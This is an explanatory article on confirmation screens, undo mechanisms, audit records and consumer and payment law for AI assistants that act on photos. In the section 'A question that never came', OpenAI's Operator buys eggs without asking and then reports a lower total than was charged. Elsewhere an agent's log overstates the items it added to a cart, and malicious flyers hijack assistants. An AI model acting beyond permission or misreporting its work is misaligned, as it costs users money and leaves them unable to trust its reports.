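In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users were often unaware that their checking had lapsed. To find out whether a confirmation step works, a developer therefore has to show people wrong orders and count how many they stop, rather than ask them whether they read the screen.

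### A question that never came

In *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025), Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator in February 2025 to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered to his home. Operator needed his logins to search the grocery services, and those logins also gave it access to the credit cards he had saved there. He had told it that it could add extra eggs on one site to see the final price, but he never told it to buy any.

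Operator switched to Instacart, and Fowler walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. The eggs cost $13.19, and delivery, service and priority fees, a bag charge and a tip brought the total to $31.43. Operator had not asked for approval, and when it reported the purchase afterwards, it gave the total as $19.68.

OpenAI had said that Operator should ask before any purchase. The company told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake, and that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". Operator was a screen agent working in a web browser, and no photo was involved, but a photo assistant that lets the model decide when to ask could fail in the same way.

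OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), published a few weeks earlier, reports a test of 607 tasks in which Operator should have asked the user to confirm. It asked 92% of the time on average, so it failed to ask in about one case in 12.

The same document describes 100 typical tasks that OpenAI ran without safeguards. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, and five of them were hard to reverse or possibly severe. Among those five were an email to the wrong recipient and a wrong item in a food order. OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. If Operator asks in 92% of cases, users would have to catch 98% of the mistakes for that to be right:

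0.90 / 0.92 ≈ 0.98

No experiment described here comes close to that. The same agent would stop about 55% of wrong actions at the 60% rate from Yan's study, and about 13% at the 13.6% rate from Anthropic's.

Later OpenAI models ask more reliably before payments. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports confirmation scores during computer use of 1.00 for financial transactions, 0.98 for high-stakes communication and 0.94 for other cases. GPT-5.2 had scored almost the same, with 1.00, 1.00 and 0.94. OpenAI doesn't state the number of tests, and a rounded score of 1.00 from a small set could hide a failure rate that matters to millions of users. The tests also differ from Operator's, so the 92% and the 0.94 aren't comparable.

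A fixed rule in the executor can make *r* 100% for a function call such as `send_email`, but such a rule is harder to apply to a screen agent's unlabelled taps.

### What the screen should show

The content of the question makes a large difference to what people catch. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them bad. In one, a user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file that it built from the raw invoices. The recipient and the file name both look fine. Four groups of 20 people used different approval screens:

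| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the result of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

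The groups were small, and Hossain and colleagues say the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, but the drop from 55% to 24% is large enough to take seriously. However, half the requests were bad, which probably kept people more alert than a long run of correct grocery orders would. The better screens also took longer to read. At 33 seconds per approval, someone who sends 30 messages a day would spend more than 15 minutes approving them, but a photo order has far less history to read than these workflows, which had up to 12 steps.

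Now take a misread phone number. A user photographs a flyer for a guided walk and asks the assistant to text the organiser. The number on the flyer ends in 0142, but the model reads 0147. If the phone asks only "Send?", the user has no way to spot the mistake. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) makes the same complaint about prompts such as "Allow this action?", which leave users "essentially guessing". A useful screen would look more like this:

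```
Text to:        555-0147  (not in your contacts)
In your photo:  [close-up of the flyer: 555-0142]
Message:        "Is there still a place on Saturday's walk?"
```

[Send to 555-0147]    [Change]    [Cancel]
```

The user can now compare two short numbers, one above the other, without hunting for the flyer. Fowler caught another of Operator's errors with this kind of comparison. Operator told him it had found an internet plan for $13 a month. That seemed too cheap, so he looked at the web page and saw "-$13". The plan cost $13 less than his current one, and Operator had missed the minus sign.

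To show the close-up, the software needs the location of each value in the photo. The model can provide a location, but that may be wrong too. A close-up that shows a logo instead of the number would at least warn the user that something is wrong.

The system should take the values from the tool call it is about to run, or from the shop, and never from the model's summary. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm had an agent put a pizza in a cart. One of them also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

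| What to show | Where the system should get it | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's full number or address, and any saved name | The tool call and the user's contacts | A misread digit, or the wrong friend |
| The product, its size and the shop's picture of it | The listing that the order would buy | A good description matched to the wrong product |
| The quantity, marked "from your request", "from the photo" or "assistant's choice" | The tool call and a record of its sources | A miscount or an invented number |
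| The total price, including delivery, fees and tip | The shop's checkout | A cheap item with expensive fees |
| The delivery address | The tool call, checked against the user's account | A misread house number |

Showing where the quantity came from would expose an invented number, such as the 20 bananas in the Octopus v3 training example. The screen could show "20, assistant's choice" so that the user knows to correct the number if it is wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a "Modify" button, so that the user can fix one value without starting again, and recommends that the agent stay paused if the user doesn't respond. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show how easily the user could recover from the action.

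The close-up doesn't help with a fraudster's address printed on a flyer, because the tool call matches the photo. At most, the screen can show that the address came only from the photo and isn't in the user's contacts. Approval screens can also be made misleading, so even a detailed one doesn't prove what will happen.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a redesigned display, again with 12 people, that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. No one in these experiments was asked to compare a value with a camera photo, so the screen described above, though a reasonable design, still needs testing.

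### Small screens, voice and blind users

The full table may not fit on the screen of a watch or small phone. The assistant can instead show the values one at a time, starting with the one where a mistake would do the most harm. For a text message that is the recipient, and for a grocery order it may be the address or the total. Cutting off long values is the worst solution, because the end of an email address often identifies the organisation that will receive the message. People who enlarge the text on an ordinary phone have the same problem, so a design that works on a watch would help them too.

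A spoken question has to be short enough to remember. "Two pineapples, nine dollars with delivery, to your home. Order them?" contains most of what the user needs. A phone number is harder to confirm by voice. The assistant can read out the digits in small groups, but the user can check them only against the flyer, which a driver can't safely do. The assistant should then save a draft and show it when the user can next look at the phone. Reading a message aloud can also reveal private details to anyone nearby.

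Checking is harder for blind users, because they may rely on the assistant to tell them what the photo contains. If the model misreads 0142 as 0147, it will probably describe the flyer as saying 0147 too. The user hears the same number twice and takes this as confirmation, although both statements come from one misreading. Showing a close-up of the photo doesn't help them, and if the same model describes the close-up aloud, it only repeats the error.

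Their photos may also have more blur, bad framing and other flaws that sharply lowered accuracy in the test by Garg and colleagues. If so, the assistant would often read photos less accurately for the people who most need a reliable check.

Users who can't see the photo need a check that doesn't depend on the same model reading it again. For a packaged product, the phone could scan the barcode and read out the product name listed by the shop. For a phone number, it could run separate text-recognition software and tell the user if the two results differ, or look up the organisation's published number. Two programs can still make the same mistake on a blurred photo, so the assistant should also tell the user when the photo is blurred and help them take another. If the results still disagree, it should keep the message as a draft until the user can confirm the number some other way, such as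 by asking a sighted person.

The confirmation screen must also work with a screen reader, the software that reads a phone's display aloud. Each value needs a text label, and the "Send" button's label should name the recipient, so that a user who jumps straight to the button still hears where the message will go. The digits should come directly from the tool call. If the model writes a friendlier version for the screen reader, a blind user may approve a different number from the one the phone will text.

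## What can be undone, and who bears the loss?

Users will miss some wrong actions, and whether these can be undone depends largely on whether anyone else has seen the result. Suppose an assistant misreads one digit on a flyer and texts a stranger. The user can delete the message or apologize, but the stranger may already have read it. If the assistant had only saved a draft, the user could have deleted it without anyone else seeing it.

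Apps use the word "undo" loosely. True undo puts everything back as it was. Delayed execution holds an action for a while so that the user can cancel it before it happens. Compensation leaves the action in place and tries to make up for it, for example with a refund or a second message correcting the first.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for true undo. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. Removing an item from a cart normally meets all three. A delivered text message fails the third, even if the sender can delete it. A paid grocery order fails the second, because only the shop can send the money back.

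*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that compensation is a separate operation with its own permissions and failures. A shop may refuse to cancel an order, or the assistant may have permission to place orders but not to request refunds.

### From a full cart to a leaked secret

| Action | What the user can do early on | What remains if they are too late |
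|---|---|---|
| Item in a cart, or a saved draft | Remove or delete it | Someone may order or send it later by accident |
| Email that the service holds for a few seconds | Cancel it before it leaves | The recipient has a copy |
| Message that the sender can delete | Delete it before the recipient looks | The recipient may have read or copied it |
| Grocery order | Cancel before the shop packs it | A return or refund, if the shop allows one |
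| Restaurant meal | Cancel before the kitchen starts | Cooked food that someone has to pay for |
| Money sent to a person | Stop the payment, if it hasn't gone through | The recipient has to agree to send it back |
| Private information | Nothing, once someone has read it | The user can change a password or warn the people affected |

Time limits for undoing an action differ between services, and they help only if the user notices the mistake in time. When OpenAI's Operator bought eggs without asking, its user found out a few minutes later from a credit card alert, so a hold of several seconds would not have helped him. Amazon's Dash Buttons were small devices that each reordered one product at a press. According to Stadler Völkel's *Amazon Dash Button*, customers could cancel an order in the app free of charge for 15 minutes, which might have been long enough for the Operator user.

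Let *w* be the share of wrong actions that the user notices in time, *u* the cost of reversing one, and *L* the loss if it stands. The average loss per wrong action is then:

*wu* + (1 − *w*)*L*

Suppose a wrong grocery order costs $30 if it stands and $1 of the user's time to cancel. If users notice half of the wrong orders in time, the average loss is $15.50. If the cancellation deadline is so short that they notice only 5% in time, the average loss is $28.55. An assistant can easily raise the share noticed in time by announcing each order as soon as it is placed and showing the shop's actual cancellation deadline. A smaller loss also makes it less worthwhile for the assistant to ask before acting.

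Few of the tools that AI agents use make changes that can be exactly undone. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes. Of the 203 that could change something, they put 115 in the least reversible class, which includes sending content to outsiders, and only 31 in the class for exact restoration. Sufi later reviewed a sample that included all 31 and assigned only two tools to that class. Sufi mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so the review doesn't establish how many tools belong there. But the disagreement suggests that developers can easily be too quick to label an action "reversible".

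Restoring an earlier state can also erase later changes. Suppose an assistant misreads a recipe and adds 20 bananas to a family's shared shopping list, and then someone else adds milk. If the assistant restores the old list, it removes the milk along with the bananas. Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring text files from saved copies likewise erased someone else's later edits. A more careful method compared the versions and kept later edits to other paragraphs, but when edits overlapped, it left the conflict unresolved.

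### Keeping the action from leaving the phone

Staging protects the user better than any of these remedies because there is no side effect to reverse and no deadline to meet. A draft addressed to a misread email address is harmless until it is sent.

A user who finds an assistant's finished draft a week later may mistake it for their own work and send it without remembering that the address came from a blurred photo. Items left in an abandoned cart pose a similar risk. An assistant could reduce both risks by labelling what it prepared, removing its own items when the user drops the task, and asking again about any address it took from a photo. Leaving the final step to the user can also cause problems when timing matters. An unsent reply doesn't reserve a table, and the prices of items in a cart can change overnight.

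Software can also hold back one step of a longer task until the other steps have succeeded. In the main example in *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), an agent books a flight, a hotel room and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix lets the bookings go ahead, because it can cancel them, but holds the email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings, possibly for a fee, and discards the email. *Cordon* (2026) proposes a similar design that holds all outside effects until software has checked the whole task.

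In one test, Atomix blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have. In another, Mohammadi and colleagues made tool calls fail at random, 30% of the time, while an agent worked on retail tasks. With Atomix, the agent finished 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving unwanted changes behind. Restoring the agent from saved checkpoints worked about as well, with 16 of 30 (53%), while six other methods managed at most 7%. But restoring a checkpoint can't recall a sent email, so Atomix's main advantage over checkpoints is the damage it prevents.

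Atomix controls when an email is sent but doesn't check whether the address is right. Developers can add their own check just before sending. Without one, Atomix would hold a message to a misread address until the rest of the task had succeeded, and then send it.

### Building an undo button for agents

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that people can judge the result of an action more easily than the code or tool call that would produce it. An agent could therefore act first and let the user reverse the result. A shopper would probably find it easier to judge a cart containing 22 pineapples than a line of code containing "22".

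For each new action, GoEX asks the language model to write a second call that reverses the first, then records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may get this wrong the first time, and let developers supply tested pairs of actions and reversals instead. Even a simple reversal needs care. To undo sending a chat message, for example, the software has to delete that message and no others.

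The GoEX paper concedes that sending an email "isn't really reversible". For such actions, GoEX limits the damage by restricting which accounts the agent can use. The paper suggests that a user might tolerate a pizza delivered to the wrong address, but not an agent with access to a bank account. It describes the design but does not measure how often its undo worked.

Undo was still uncommon in 2026, when *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, called rollback "the rarest capability". It found that reversing outside effects, such as payments, was even rarer.

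*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the few measurements of how well an agent can undo its actions. Its prototype, TaskVM, operates apps through the screen and marks each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. When the user asks to go back, TaskVM first shows which steps it can restore and which it can't. It restored the earlier state in four of six trials. Two simpler agents using the same model failed in all their trials (three for one, five for the other), but neither had a command for restoring anything. The comparison shows that agents need such a command, but there were too few trials to show how reliable it is. TaskVM also took about twice as long as the simplest agent.

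In a separate study, 37 people used TaskVM and a chat interface that replayed the same recorded actions with the same outcomes. They said they trusted TaskVM more and felt more control over recovery when using it. A good recovery screen can evidently make people feel safer even when the results are identical, so developers should test whether the undo works as well as whether users trust it.

A phone agent may also catch its own mistake before any harm occurs. *AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) put emulated phones in the state that followed an agent's first mistake and had various agents take over. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 50% of 80 tasks from that point, compared with 55% from a clean start. The older Gemini Flash 3.0 dropped from 40% to 27.5%, but reached 67.5% when run inside the MobileRun framework, which lets it reassess the screen and plan again. The tests included only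 recoverable mistakes, so these figures apply to an agent that has opened the wrong product page, but not to one that has already bought the product.

### The order that went through twice

Retrying an order that seems to have failed can create a second one. Suppose the shop accepts an order for two pineapples, but the phone loses its connection before the confirmation arrives. The assistant can't tell whether the order went through, and if it simply tries again, the shop will send four pineapples.

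*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small language models, of three and eight billion parameters, on 12 business tasks. The models completed about 84% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation of an action was lost and the software simply retried, it duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the software sends with every attempt at the same action. A server that has already processed the label doesn't carry out the action again. In the two payment tasks, keys reduced duplicates from 60% and 35% of trials to zero. But across all 12 tasks the rate fell only to 45%, because three of the servers recognized the keys and the rest didn't. If a shop doesn't support keys, the assistant should check the user's order history before trying again, or ask the user to check.

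### What the assistant did, and who can prove it

A user has to know what happened before they can reverse it. In its security post on Gemini Intelligence, Google promised that Android's Privacy Dashboard would show which AI assistants had been active in the past 24 hours and which apps each had used. This would help a user who wonders why a shopping app was open overnight.

The history would help much less with a wrong order. As described, it lists assistants and apps, but not products, prices or recipients. It also covers only a day. A wrong product may arrive two days after the order, and a wrong charge may go unnoticed until the monthly statement.

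A more useful record would contain the user's request, the relevant part of the photo, the exact tool call, whether the user approved it, and the shop's order number. The executor should write it, because a model's own account may be wrong, as Operator's was about the price of the eggs. Keeping photos for months creates a privacy risk, so the phone could store only the part that supplied the name or number, and let the user delete it.

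In *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked whether Siri AI has an audit trail that would let an app show users what was done and when. An Apple engineer replied that the session was about a different framework and suggested asking elsewhere.

For purchases, the shop's confirmation is a good substitute for the assistant's record, because it doesn't depend on the assistant storing or reporting the details accurately. EU law requires online shops to send a confirmation in a lasting form, such as an email, no later than delivery. It must include the product's main characteristics and the total price.

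### Google's terms and the shop's duties

Google states on a help page that users are responsible for Gemini's actions, including unexpected purchases. This covers only the relationship between users and Google. The shop and the bank have their own legal duties, so Google's statement doesn't settle what users can demand from them.

The main EU law is *Directive 2011/83/EU* (2011) on consumer rights. Directly before a customer places an online order that costs money, the shop must clearly display the product's main characteristics and the total price. The order button may carry only the words "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If the shop breaks the button rule, the order doesn't bind the customer.

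In a case brought by a consumer association, Munich's Higher Regional Court ruled on January 10, 2019, that Amazon's Dash Buttons violated the German version of this rule (summarized in OLG München, *Unzulässigkeit des Angebots eines "Dash Buttons" für Bestellungen bei Amazon*, 2019). The device lacked the required wording, and customers didn't get the price and product details immediately before they pressed it. The court also rejected terms that let Amazon change the price or send a substitute product.

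A German court ruled against Amazon's Dash Button even though customers had 15 minutes to cancel an order for free. A photo assistant that orders as soon as it hears "order two for me", without displaying a price, is arguably similar enough that shops should worry, but the court did not rule on such assistants. Its ruling was also not yet final when *Verbot von Amazon Dash-Button* (Becker, 2019) reported that Amazon planned to ask Germany's Federal Court of Justice for permission to appeal.

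A screen agent uses the shop's normal checkout, where the order button may have the required label, but the agent taps it without any human reading it. The directive requires the consumer to acknowledge explicitly that the order costs money, and it doesn't mention software that taps on the consumer's behalf. A court could treat the tap as the user's own, since the user sent the agent, or decide that nobody acknowledged the cost. This uncertainty doesn't arise if the agent stops at checkout and the user places the order.

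So far this question is mostly about future products, because neither Siri AI on iPhones nor Gemini's screen automation has launched in the EU.

### Returning the blender but not the pineapple

EU customers can also withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of receiving the goods. They don't have to give a reason, so nobody has to establish whether the assistant misread a photo, followed a hidden instruction or did what the user asked. The shop must refund the price and standard delivery, while the customer usually pays to send the goods back. This compensates the customer but doesn't truly undo the purchase.

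The exceptions cover many of the things people would order from a photo. Buyers have no right to return goods that spoil quickly, which would normally include a pineapple or a cooked meal. The right also doesn't apply to catering or leisure services booked for a specific date. A European whose assistant booked the wrong tour for six people from a photo of a hotel brochure would have to rely on the tour operator's own cancellation terms. Goods outside these exceptions, such as a blender or a bag of rice, are much easier to return.

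Since June 19, 2026, EU rules have also required online sellers to provide an electronic withdrawal function, often called a withdrawal button. Before that, customers often had to search for forms, write emails or work through support pages, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update*. The button makes an existing right easier to use but doesn't extend it to exempt goods such as pineapples. A screen agent that can place an order could presumably find the withdrawal button too.

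Lawyers disagree about how widely the new EU withdrawal button rule applied at the start. K&L Gates' *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026) describes it as in effect through national laws in all member states. Van Bael & Bellis' *The online withdrawal button* (2026), written in June, lists France, Germany and Italy among the countries that had passed such laws but reports that Belgium had not. A user in a country without such a law would still have the older right to withdraw by email or form.

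### When the bank asks who authorized it

US law limits how much people can lose to unauthorized electronic transfers, such as debit card purchases and payments between individuals. Under the federal regulation *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* (eCFR), someone who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it can lose at most $50. After that the limit is $500, but it doesn't cover transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the first unauthorized one.

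If no card was lost or stolen, the customer owes nothing as long as they report the transfer within those 60 days. According to Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a bank can't raise these limits by contract or on the grounds that the customer was careless.

All of this depends on whether a transfer counts as "unauthorized". Suppose an assistant sends $200 from a user's bank account to the wrong person, and the user reports it the same week. The user loses nothing if the transfer was unauthorized, but these rules don't return any of the $200 if it was authorized.

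The legal definition of an unauthorized transfer works against people who use assistants. Bankers' Compliance Consulting's *Regulation E* quotes the regulation, which defines it as a transfer that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and that gives the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or login, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it.

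A bank could therefore argue in two ways. If an assistant counts as a person, the user gave it access, so the exclusion applies. If it is only a tool, the user started the transfer. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) takes the first view and considers such a transfer presumptively authorized, even if the agent did something the consumer never intended. CBA, a trade association whose members are mostly large US banks, likewise warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes, a reading that would benefit its members.

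Attacks are harder to classify. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, treats a payment as unauthorized if a third party gets into the account by fraud and starts the payment (CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*). That covers a thief who tricks someone into revealing a password and then uses it to make a payment. An attacker who uses a malicious flyer never gets the password, but tricks an assistant that already has access into starting the payment. The user could argue that the attacker took control of the account through the assistant, while the bank could reply that the attacker never had access.

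Credit cards give the user somewhat more protection. Goodwin notes that a purchase counts as authorized if the buyer had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But the cardholder can dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. This would help if the assistant ordered pineapples and the shop sent mangoes. It would help less if the assistant mistook pineapples in the photo for mangoes and ordered mangoes, although the user could still try to refuse the delivery.

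JD Supra's *When AI Clicks "Pay"* predicts many disputes in which an agent misunderstands what the user wants and buys a more expensive product. The customer calls the charge unauthorized, while the bank and the shop regard it as a valid purchase. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), by contrast, considers current commercial practices robust against such errors. In its example, an agent tries to buy a book that would exceed the user's credit limit, and the purchase fails. A credit limit stops very large mistaken purchases, but it would hardly have stopped the purchase of a $31 box of eggs.

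### Rules that may decide it first

In October 2025, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that courts had not yet applied the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, to autonomous AI systems. A year later, no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK dealt specifically with purchases by AI agents, according to Chargeflow (2026), a company that helps shops with payment disputes.

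FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* argues that card companies' private rules will determine how disputes over agents' purchases work long before a court or legislature does. Chargeflow reports that Visa's rules of October 24, 2026, make the cardholder responsible for what an agent provider does and add no new procedure for disputes. If so, Visa's rules put users in much the same position as Google's help page does.

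According to Chargeflow, the European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, dated November 11, 2026, could let consumers set how freely an agent may buy for them and expose companies to fines of up to 6% of turnover. It is not yet law.

Chargeflow also advises shops to keep a signed record of the customer's consent and an order confirmation for 120 days. A shop that does this would still have evidence about a disputed purchase long after Google's planned activity history had dropped the entry. Users would be wise to save the photo and the order confirmation until they have checked the delivery and the card statement.

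### What a signature can prove

Shops want proof that a customer approved what an agent bought. Google's Agent Payments Protocol provides this through mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user authorized. Other protocols standardize the checkout. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes two, the Agentic Commerce Protocol and the Universal Commerce Protocol, which let agents and shops exchange order details.

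A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The user's device keeps the private key *k* secret and uses it to compute a signature *s* from the exact text of the order, *m*. Anyone with the matching public key *K* can then check it:

*s* = Sign(*k*, *m*)

Verify(*K*, *m*, *s*) = true

If someone changes even one character of *m*, the check fails, so a shop can't turn a signed order for 2 pineapples at $9 into one for 22 at $99. Nor can a customer easily claim to have approved something else. This protects both sides as long as only the customer can use the private key.

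But the calculation doesn't use the photo. If the user photographed a mango, the assistant read "pineapple", and the user approved the order without noticing, *m* contains the wrong fruit and the signature is still valid. The same is true if the user approves a payment to a fraudster's account printed on a flyer. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly notes that hijacked agents can still produce transactions that satisfy every authorization rule.

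The signature proves even less if the user signs a budget in advance. A mandate to spend up to $40 on groceries at one shop shows that a $12 order there was within the limit, but not that the user wanted the items ordered.

A mandate may also leave out what the agent was shown. In *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), an agent must book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The page lists a nightly rate that includes a mandatory charge but doesn't mention tax, so the agent can't tell whether the total is within budget. If the final bill is too high, a mandate can show what the budget was, but only the agent has a record of the terms on the page.

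A signed mandate could even make it harder for a user who never wanted the mango order to dispute having approved it. The shop can produce a valid signature over the exact product and price, and the user then has to explain that they tapped "approve" without reading. To show that the assistant misread the photo, the user would need the photo and a record of which words in the order came from it.
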